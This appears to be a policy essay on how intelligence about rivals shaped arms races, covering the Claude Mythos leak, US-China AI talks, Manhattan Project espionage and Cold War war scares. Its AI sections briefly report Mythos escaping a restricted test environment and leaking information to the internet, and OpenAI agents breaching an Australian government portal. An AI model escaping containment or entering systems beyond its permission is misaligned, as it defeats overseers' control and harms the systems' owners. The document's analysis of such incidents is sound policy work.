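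The leak came too late to give much warning. Training was over, and Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 12 days after Fortune's report. A state that regularly checked the store might have seen the draft sooner, and Nolan notes that AI coding tools make this kind of search much easier. But a training log could have shown the model improving during the run.

Anthropic had a second accident in late March, when it released nearly 2,000 source code files for Claude Code, its programming tool. Unlike the Mythos draft, these files gave adversaries something to copy. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark cited a security researcher, Aaron Turner, who thought the release would help adversaries catch up faster.

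### Chinese reactions to the April announcement

The official announcement contained much more than the draft. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that the model had found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, and had escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. Anthropic said that some of these abilities had emerged from general improvements without deliberate training. It withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave access for defensive work to a list of companies that included Apple, Google and Microsoft but no Chinese company.

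Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic's claims. ChinaTalk, which translated a selection of their reactions, describes the mood as slightly grudging esteem and found few people loudly disputing them. An anonymous security researcher said that if everything in Anthropic's technical post was true, half the people in internet security should jump into a river, but then explained that this was hyperbole and that the published flaws were not serious enough to empty anyone's payment account. The researcher thought the real change was that people with little skill would be able to mount attacks that used to take an expert months.

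The suspicion was mainly about Anthropic's motives. Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for entrepreneurs, compared the restricted release to collecting protection money, because a company announces that dangerous AI is coming and then charges approved customers to be safe from it. Cyber Zen Heart, a technology commentator, saw both real caution and an attempt to control prices. Someone who thinks Anthropic is exploiting fear can still believe the model is dangerous, and the protection-money theory depends on the danger being real.

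Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC were more alarmed. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same open-source software as their American counterparts, and Mythos had found serious flaws in it. Glasswing members could learn of a flaw and fix their systems while Chinese companies still had to find it for themselves. A published fix would normally reach Chinese users too, so the disadvantage is greatest between the discovery of a flaw and the publication of its fix. It could last longer for organizations that are slow to install updates.

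Founder Park also predicted that if the best models were no longer on public sale, companies that trailed would be unable to distill them and would struggle even to find out how they worked. American laboratories would become more secretive to prevent leaks. Rivals would then depend far more on stolen information. The prediction has been only partly right so far. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with added safeguards, to the public in June. But The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reports that Washington cut off all foreign access to Mythos that month.

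Cyber Zen Heart was the only commentator in ChinaTalk's selection to use the leaked files, and only to show that Anthropic had added a new tier to its product line. The others responded to the announcement. The leaked files largely agreed with what Anthropic later said in public, and a spokesperson had confirmed the main point on the first day. The leak might have mattered more if the two accounts had conflicted, because readers would then have had to decide which to believe.

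### How good Mythos was

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. An attacker needs both a flaw and a working way to exploit it, so a model that is much better only at exploiting flaws is most dangerous to organizations that have not yet fixed known ones.

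This supports part of the leaked claim that Mythos was far ahead of other models. It also suggests that IDC's analysts misplaced some of their emphasis. The discovery of previously unknown flaws was one of the areas where they most feared a widening gap, but the evidence of a practical gain there was weaker. Their worry about slow repairs was better founded, because a model that quickly turns a known flaw into an attack leaves defenders less time to install a fix.

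### What officials in Beijing feared

In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were growing anxious about Mythos. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, anonymous people familiar with the matter said that officials saw the model as a potential offensive cyber weapon and resented that China could not have it even for ordinary use. Their account came weeks before a summit at which Beijing wanted concessions, so some of them may have wanted Washington to hear it.

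Fear of the model's abilities was reasonable. The Next Web cites an assessment in which Mythos wrote working attack code on its first attempt more than 83% of the time. It was much harder for Beijing to judge whether the American government would use Mythos against China. The Trump administration had banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools, and the company was challenging the ban in court. The ban made an American attack using Mythos look less likely, but Chinese officials could not rule out that an agency had a secret exemption, and test scores would not have revealed one.

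The same report said that Beijing was preparing countermeasures, such as sanctioning American AI companies or adding them to a list of restricted entities. Officials were drafting these in case Washington acted first, not in response to Mythos. After the release of Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on developers that steal American intellectual property. A penalty on Anthropic would have had little effect on the company, because it does not operate in China.

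### China's own Mythos

In June, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai said that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year. Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* then asked its writers what Beijing would do with such a model. They considered an ordinary open release, a staged release like Glasswing, and a secret model that only its developer and the government could use. Four of them put the chance of the last outcome at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%.

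Irene Zhang, who gave the highest estimate, pointed out that China had hidden industrial cities from American and Soviet intelligence during the Cold War. She argued that a model would be easier to hide because satellite images reveal little about the computing inside a data center. Hiding the people would be harder. China has few star AI researchers and most of them know each other, so colleagues might notice if several disappeared into a secret project. Her co-writer Jordan thought secrecy much less likely, partly because he believed Xi had learned not to rely on the state alone to produce breakthroughs.

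The Mythos timeline gives a rough figure for how long an American laboratory may hold back a finished model. Anthropic had finished training Mythos by March 26 and put a model of that class on general sale on June 9, at least 75 days after training ended. That delay is close to the two months that ChinaTalk added to the measured gap between American and Chinese models.

### The agreement of September 2026

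Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. According to the Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

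The American fact sheet describes the same two steps in nearly the same words, but calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use that term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* notes that the ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of Xi's view. The disagreement is harmless, but it shows that the two governments could leave the same meeting with different accounts of what they had agreed.

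On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the governments to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier mentioned AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, as possible topics.

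Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump also said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. By early December there was no public sign that the incident channel was operating.

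Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gave him more freedom to approve the talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If so, a stolen log that made China look closer than expected could weaken American support for the talks, even if the log was wrong.

### What the channel could and could not correct

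The governments have not publicly defined an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in the same article, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash. The governments also have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

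The channel would be most useful when one country mistakes an accident for an attack. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche gave the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents had already got into an Australian government data portal. He said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate.

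A denial alone would do little, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. Suppose American agents appear in a Chinese power company's network, and Beijing puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. Washington replies that they have escaped from a company's test. If it would say so in either case, the chance stays at 30%. But suppose it also identifies the accounts involved, and the agents stop within an hour. If an innocent government could manage this 90% of the time, and an attacker would do it only 20% of the time, the chance of an attack becomes

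(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. The figures are invented, but they show why the people at each end would need technical staff and the authority to make a company act.

Misjudgments of a rival's progress would be much harder to correct. If Beijing asked whether an American laboratory was keeping a far stronger model private, Washington might say no either way. Shared testing methods could help with released models, because how far a model such as DeepSeek's V4 appears to lag depends heavily on which tests are used. For unreleased models, each side would still need a way to check the other's answers, and the September agreement does not provide for inspections.

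The channel also could not easily settle a dispute over spying, because one government could reassure the other about an intruder only by admitting to espionage. Even a suspicion may be too awkward to raise. Jensen Huang had recently resigned as head of Nvidia after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe company secrets had been compromised. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the matter in Shenzhen, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

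A government also cannot warn its rival about an incident it has not heard of. OpenAI's agent breached the Australian portal in June 2026, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. If the portal had been Chinese and OpenAI had been just as slow to tell Washington, Beijing could have spent three months investigating an apparent American attack before any American official knew about the breach.

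## Espionage and the first atomic bombs

People who write about an AI arms race often compare it with the race to build the atomic bomb, which spying affected in two different ways. Germany was not seriously trying to build a bomb, but Allied intelligence could not prove this, so the United States hurried to build one first. Soviet agents copied so much from the American program that the first Soviet bomb was nearly identical to an American one.

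### The German program

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938, and many physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany was as much as two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. American work went slowly until late 1941, when the government launched what became the Manhattan Project.

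In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German work. He had assumed that German physicists would reach the same conclusions as their American colleagues and that their government would act on them. But around that time the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort, and kept only a small research program, mostly on reactors. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that when Germany's armaments minister asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg how much money he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that the minister thought the physicists weren't serious.

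The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a source in German scientific publishing, had concluded that the German program was making no real progress. It could easily account for Heisenberg's movements, and it saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but he refused to treat this as settled because of repeated reports that Germany had enough uranium.

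The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers, followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how close Germany was to building a bomb. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found a large collection of papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg, as HistoryNet recounts. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the following spring, when the Allies had seized the remaining German materials and scientists.

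### Why the work went on

Groves had a reasonable case for caution. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of a history of American atomic intelligence by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, Joshua Rovner argues that a false positive did little harm in that war, while a false negative could have done enormous harm. If facing a German bomb without an American one would have been 100 times as bad as building an unneeded bomb, stopping made sense only if the chance of a German bomb was below 1%. The British evidence could not convince Groves that it was that low. Rovner adds that false positives can do more harm in other cases, and gives the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example.

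Another reviewer, Timothy McDonnell, points out that the United States became confident only after invading Germany and gaining access to its scientists and laboratories. Neither Washington nor Beijing could settle a question about the other's AI program that way.

After American officials learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, McDonnell writes, work on their own continued at the same pace, and they began to justify it by the possibility of a future conflict with the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had already heard this reason. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, but he said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that he stayed because he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut.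 He left that December, after learning that Germany had abandoned its project.

Rotblat was the only scientist at Los Alamos to leave for this reason. He later wrote that some of his colleagues wanted to see whether the theory worked, some hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

When Rotblat asked to leave, security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that parts of it were invented, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless. At the time, at least three real Soviet spies were working at Los Alamos, and none knew about the others, according to the US Department of Energy history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995).

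Einstein told Newsweek that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project*. In 1954 he called signing his letter to Roosevelt his one great mistake, but added that the German danger was some justification, according to The Jerusalem Post's *This Week in History*. The United States might well have built the bomb without him. In October 1941 Roosevelt heard about a British study that had found a bomb was possible, and that study did not depend on Einstein's letter.

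Germany knew even less about its rivals, since none of its spies got inside the Manhattan Project. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes secret recordings of captured German physicists hearing the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed the authorities. Each side knew little about the other and had assumed its rival was much like itself, which led the Americans to hurry and the Germans to relax.

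### What Soviet spies supplied

The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team. He described the implosion method, in which ordinary explosives squeeze plutonium until it sets off a nuclear chain reaction. He also supplied data on plutonium, which Soviet scientists could not measure because they had no samples. A younger physicist, Theodore Hall, sent less detailed reports that confirmed some of what Fuchs had said.

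The confirmation was valuable because Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project from late 1944, suspected that the reports were a trick. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, quotes an officer who said Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into wasting huge sums on work with no future. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, wrote that the intelligence pointed to new methods and let him skip many laborious stages of research. Under pressure to finish quickly, he and his chief designer chose to copy the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its version on August 29, 1949.

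Kurchatov had to hide where his ideas came from. He suggested promising lines of research in meetings, and his colleagues then did the work independently. Many of them credited him with remarkable intuition. This secrecy must have used up some of the time the spies had saved.

Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union range from six months to about three years. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies a saving of two or three years. The Department of Energy history gives a figure of at least 12 to 18 months. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs's spying alone. All of these are historians' judgments about what would otherwise have happened, and nobody can test them.

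Soviet physicists could use the stolen material because they were already skilled. In 1941 two of them calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of the right uranium isotope. They later said that the intelligence helped them avoid wrong approaches but left them many problems to solve.

Stolen documents could not provide uranium, and according to Holloway, the Soviet Union did not know in August 1945 where it would get enough. A Soviet team searching Germany that year found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov reportedly believed had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, but even with the American design, the Soviet Union had to shut down its first plutonium production reactor for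 a year.

### Knowing that the project existed

Soviet agents also reported that the American project existed, how large it was and when it would test a bomb. Like AI training metrics, this information gave warning without showing how to build anything. In April 1942 a young physicist, Georgii Flerov, warned Stalin of the danger after noticing a public clue: British and American journals had almost stopped publishing on fission.

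The British study that helped persuade Churchill and Roosevelt reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody there acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Beria suspected a trap. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, describes how further reports slowly changed the Kremlin's assumption that an atomic bomb was far in the future. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942.

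The small Soviet project grew slowly. In *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1944), Kurchatov told Beria that foreign countries had gathered scientific and engineering power on a scale never seen before, and that Soviet work remained "completely unsatisfactory". Eight months later, he and Beria were still asking for only 400 more people for his laboratory. Just before the first American test, agents reported that it would take place on July 10, 1945, with an expected yield of five kilotons. The test took place on July 16 and was about four times as powerful as predicted.

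Stalin made the bomb his highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima. By then he had received almost four years of secret warnings. The warnings had convinced Kurchatov, who understood the physics, but not the politicians who controlled funding. It is unclear whether the bombing surprised Stalin. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Fuchs had reported the plan to use the weapon against Japan, but Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew.

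After the war, Fuchs's information showed that the United States had very few bombs: nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. These were far too few to seriously threaten the Soviet Union, according to Carnegie Quarterly. Accurate intelligence did not make Stalin more cooperative. He was determined to show that the bomb did not frighten him, and knowing how small the American stockpile was probably made it easier for him to take a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe.

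### A shorter monopoly and a faster race

On July 1, 1949, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb before mid-1951. The Soviet Union tested one less than two months after that estimate. The CIA's date is close to Holloway's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have succeeded without spies, so it may have been roughly right for a program without stolen secrets. Jackson and colleagues also blame the CIA's error on a widespread American belief that Soviet science was backward.

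The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years. By Holloway's dates, it would have lasted six or seven without Soviet espionage. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the West did not wage preventive war during those four years. So a longer monopoly might have changed less than the dates suggest, though a nervous government might have behaved differently.

The discovery of the spying also had consequences. Fuchs signed a confession in January 1950, and four days later President Truman ordered work to continue on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the case affected that order but says it definitely influenced his second directive. Advocates of the hydrogen bomb had argued that the Soviet Union might already be ahead in developing one.

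### The lessons AI writers draw

The forum essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* uses this history to argue that spying on AI projects would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. Its author accepts that spies saved the Soviet bomb project about two or three years, and thinks this may have mattered a great deal, since Stalin backed North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he expected his new bomb to deter American intervention. Less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees were spies, yet they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

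The essay also compares controls on uranium with controls on AI chips. The United States and Britain had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. The Soviet Union's low-quality ore was poorly suited to a uranium bomb but adequate for making plutonium, so the stolen plutonium design weakened the Western controls. Stolen training methods could weaken controls on AI chips in the same way.

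One critic replied in the comments that a leader can slow down for safety only if it knows it is ahead. Without spying or openness, a cautious government would hurry because it would assume its rival was at least as advanced. The critic also doubted that spying adds much hostility, since governments already expect it. The author answered that AI companies can keep their techniques secret while letting everyone know roughly how capable their systems are. The author also said that an unexpected spy in a very sensitive job causes real anger. The critic then asked how anyone would arrange honest and credible disclosure.

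The German case supports the critic, because the Americans raced for more than two years against a rival that had nearly given up. The Soviet case supports the author's fears about a shrinking lead and growing hostility. The critic and the author also disagree about how far to trust formal models of a race.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of developing AI that matches humans at every mental task. In 2024 a congressional commission had called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build such AI first. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a special body to track adversaries' progress, and wants the project's leaders to remain willing to abandon the race if they cannot proceed safely. The history of Alsos suggests that tracking adversaries would be easier than abandoning the race. Alsos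 tracked Germany's progress for the Manhattan Project, and its finding that Germany was not competing did not stop the work.

### How far the comparison holds

AI secrets are easier to use than bomb designs. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description of the bomb by 1945 but needed mines, reactors and four more years to produce one, whereas stolen model weights need only suitable chips to run on. Training a better model is more like building the bomb, because it takes far more chips than running a stolen one, and China is short of chips. Some knowledge is also hard to steal. The forum essay's example is research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying, which people usually learn by working with someone who has it.

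The Manhattan Project had no American competitor. Today, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would keep racing each other even if Washington learned that China had given up, and Chinese companies compete with each other too. Better intelligence about the foreign rival might therefore do little to slow development. Competition within each country also complicates spying, because a spy at one company may learn nothing about the model that will take the lead.

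AI progress is also much more public than atomic research was in 1943. American testers can run a new Chinese model within days of its release, so Washington is unlikely to spend years racing a Chinese program that has stalled. It is more likely to misjudge a lead by several months, because laboratories have not yet released their best models. If companies release less, that uncertainty will grow, and officials may find it as hard as Groves did to accept that a rival is hiding nothing.

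## The missile gap and the Soviet search for signs of a first strike

In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had very few. Twenty years later, the KGB, the Soviet security service, searched the West for signs of a coming nuclear attack. Some of its officers sent home alarming reports that they did not believe.

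### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That year the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The Azerbaijani news site Minval summarizes an autumn 2026 Foreign Policy article about the forecast.

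The Air Force had based its figure on the most missiles that Soviet factories could build, and assumed that the Soviet Union would build that many. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The Air Force also had an interest in a high estimate, because it would operate many of the missiles that the United States built in response.

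American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found few missiles, but they had covered only part of the country, so nobody could rule out missiles elsewhere. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, but he could not publish his evidence without admitting to the flights. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election and won.

In August 1960 an American satellite sent back its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The following June, the intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. By September, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, using reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, and more photographs. Even that was probably too high. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was so big that it traveled by rail and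 needed an enormous launch site, so if analysts saw no launch sites in photographs of the land along the railways, they could be fairly sure there were no missiles there.

### Why the United States kept building

The new estimate settled the argument about the gap but did little to slow American production. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 54 larger Titan missiles, and 656 missiles on submarines.

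Part of the reason was that Kennedy, who had promised to close the gap, expanded the missile programs in his first months in office, before the September estimate. Air Force leaders wanted several times as many Minutemen as they eventually got. The official purpose of the missiles also changed. The United States now wanted enough of them to survive a Soviet attack and strike back, and that goal did not depend on the Soviet Union being ahead. American work on the atomic bomb had likewise continued after the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb.

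The photographs could show only the launchers that existed in the summer of 1961. An American missile ordered that summer would be in service for years, so planners had to guess how many missiles the Soviet Union would build in that time. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By then the Soviet Union was also building missiles quickly, which he said was partly a reaction to the American build-up.

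The true count was much less comforting to Moscow. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles and hundreds of bombers, and could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. Khrushchev could no longer bluff about Soviet missile strength. A year later he was putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which many historians see partly as an attempt to make up for the weakness Gilpatric had exposed.

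### What the KGB asked its officers to find

Germany's surprise attack in 1941 nearly destroyed the Soviet Union, and a CIA monograph (1997) concludes that memories of it influenced Moscow's later search for signs of an American attack. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, began that search in the spring of 1981. He told a KGB conference that President Reagan's new administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. The KGB called the search RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

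The fullest American account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The Board, a group of outside advisers to the White House, read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It found that formal instructions went first to KGB stations in the United States and then to those in Western Europe. In February 1983 Moscow told London and other stations in NATO countries that an attack would come seven to ten days after NATO's preliminary decision to launch one, so the stations had to notice the decision or its earliest consequences.

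The KGB asked officers to watch movements of money and gold on Wall Street and sales of fine jewelry and rare paintings. It told its London station to observe banks, slaughterhouses and post offices. Its lists of signs also included drives for blood donors, unusually full car parks at government buildings, and museums that closed to move their collections. Each sign had some logic, since a government expecting nuclear war might well store more blood, for example. But people also give blood, sell paintings and work late in peacetime.

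According to the Board, none of the London officers who reported on politics and worked on RYAN believed an attack was close. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and thought their station might be partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. They kept sending whatever they could find. Their colleague Oleg Gordievsky, who was secretly working for the British, later said that stations had to report alarming information even when they doubted it.

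Headquarters rewarded this habit, and in March 1984 it praised its London station for a report on a local campaign for blood donors. That month the station also took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB reports from abroad usually did not name specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not tell that the secret cable repeated a newspaper story. The Board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which made them more worried.

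Both examples come from four months after November 1983, the most dangerous moment of the period. They are good evidence of how the system worked, but not of what Soviet leaders believed that November.

### How selective reports build a case

Suppose the KGB watches for 20 independent signs. Each has a 90% chance of appearing if the United States is preparing an attack and a 60% chance if it is not. Before anyone looks, the chance of an attack is one in 1,000. In an ordinary month, about 12 of the signs appear.

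Each sign that appears multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If officers report only those 12, headquarters gets

(1/999) × 1.5¹² ≈ 0.13

which is a chance of about 11%. Each missing sign should multiply the odds by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. With the eight missing signs included, the odds fall to

0.13 × 0.25⁸ ≈ 0.000002

or about two in a million. The figures are invented, but they show that honest reports of real events can produce a serious false alarm if nobody reports what did not happen.

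The KGB required its stations to report every two weeks from February 1983, even if they had nothing new to say. These reports could have helped if officers had listed the signs they looked for and did not find. The London station often failed to send them, and Moscow had to keep reminding it.

### A score with a danger line

The KGB also used a computer model to judge how tempting a target the Soviet Union had become. Its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became much stronger overall. About 200 employees fed the model data on the economies, armed forces and politics of the two countries, in 40,000 weighted elements. The model set American power at 100, so that in effect

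score = 100 × Soviet power / American power

The Board reports that the KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at a score of 60, would have preferred 70, and treated 40 as critical. By 1984 the score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

A score of this kind can fall while a country grows stronger. If Soviet power had grown by 2% a year and American power by 4%, the score would have gone from 45 to 40 in about six years without any Soviet loss. An error of only 11% would also have moved the score by the same amount. The designers had to decide how much a submarine was worth compared with a ton of grain or a reserve of foreign currency, and they probably could not do this that precisely. They reportedly chose the elements by asking what had been decisive in the Second World War, which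 was fought almost entirely without nuclear weapons.

The Board thought the model may have appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all had trained as engineers. Monthly reports based on it reportedly went to the Politburo, the small group that ran the country. But the Board called the model's influence on the Politburo "not clear" and found no evidence that the score was tied to any war plan.

Other evidence casts further doubt on the figure of 45. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles uses East German and Czechoslovak records to argue that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. The Warsaw Pact's intelligence services were arguing about which signs to include and did not settle on a final list of 292 until 1986. In October 1983 the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions had yet to be made. However, the Board says the model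 had been running since 1979. The KGB may have been using an early version while it argued about a better one. If so, its own specialists had little reason to trust the score.

### Able Archer 83

Relations between the superpowers were very bad by the autumn of 1983. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The United States was about to place new Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated that these would give Moscow only about eight minutes' warning. The missiles' range was 1,800 kilometers, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500.

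Able Archer was NATO's yearly rehearsal of the procedures for using nuclear weapons, and in 1983 it ran from November 7 to 11. In its scenario, a war began in Yemen and spread through Syria and Iran until Soviet forces had taken Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway (Miles 2021, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*). Headquarters staff mostly practiced exchanging messages, without moving large numbers of troops. But in 1983 they also tried new procedures and simulated moving NATO forces through several levels of alert, and some American aircraft crews practiced with realistic dummy warheads.

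The Soviet military reacted far more strongly than it had to earlier exercises. According to the Board, it flew more than 36 intelligence missions, moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them, and put some aircraft on 30-minute readiness around the clock. It also stopped almost all other flights from November 4 to 10, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. On November 8 or 9, Moscow asked KGB stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases. American intelligence saw no sign of the much larger mobilization it would have expected before a Soviet attack.

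Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, noticed some of this and advised against raising the American alert level to match. A later report said that all units of the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had joined the alert, and that it included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Perroots (1989), in *End of Tour Report Addendum*, called the two pieces of intelligence together "much more ominous". He added that the American warning system had never registered the alert. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) reports that he also asked what might have happened if American forces had begun to prepare as well.

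The Soviet Union was collecting too many false signs of an attack, while the United States had missed evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid of one. In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies told the president that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The Board thought this far too confident. It recommended that analysts set out several explanations and estimate both how likely each was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. An analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought Soviet talk of war was probably propaganda and still have advised caution, because treating real fear as propaganda could have led to nuclear war.

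### Was it a near miss?

The Board concluded that some Soviet leaders truly feared an attack, and that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), a private research group that fought for 12 years to get the Board's report released, said it showed that the war scare was real. Nate Jones, who worked there, argues that Soviet leaders feared Able Archer could be an actual attack. Several popular books go further and say that the world came to the brink of nuclear war.

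Miles thinks these accounts rely too much on Gordievsky and on American documents. Nobody has found the urgent telegram that Gordievsky remembered, and KGB officers then in Washington do not recall it. The Politburo discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise, on November 15. It had called an emergency meeting within a day or so of the airliner's destruction, so it would probably have met about a suspected nuclear attack too. In late September, a Soviet satellite system had given a false warning of incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be an error, and the General Staff accepted this at once, which is hard to explain if commanders were expecting an attack.

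The Warsaw Pact also had much better sources than blood drives. East German officers knew the outline of the exercise in advance and wrote that it did not reflect how NATO saw the real situation. Their best spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers listened every hour to a test signal on the system NATO would have used to order a nuclear strike, and they believed they would recognize a real order.

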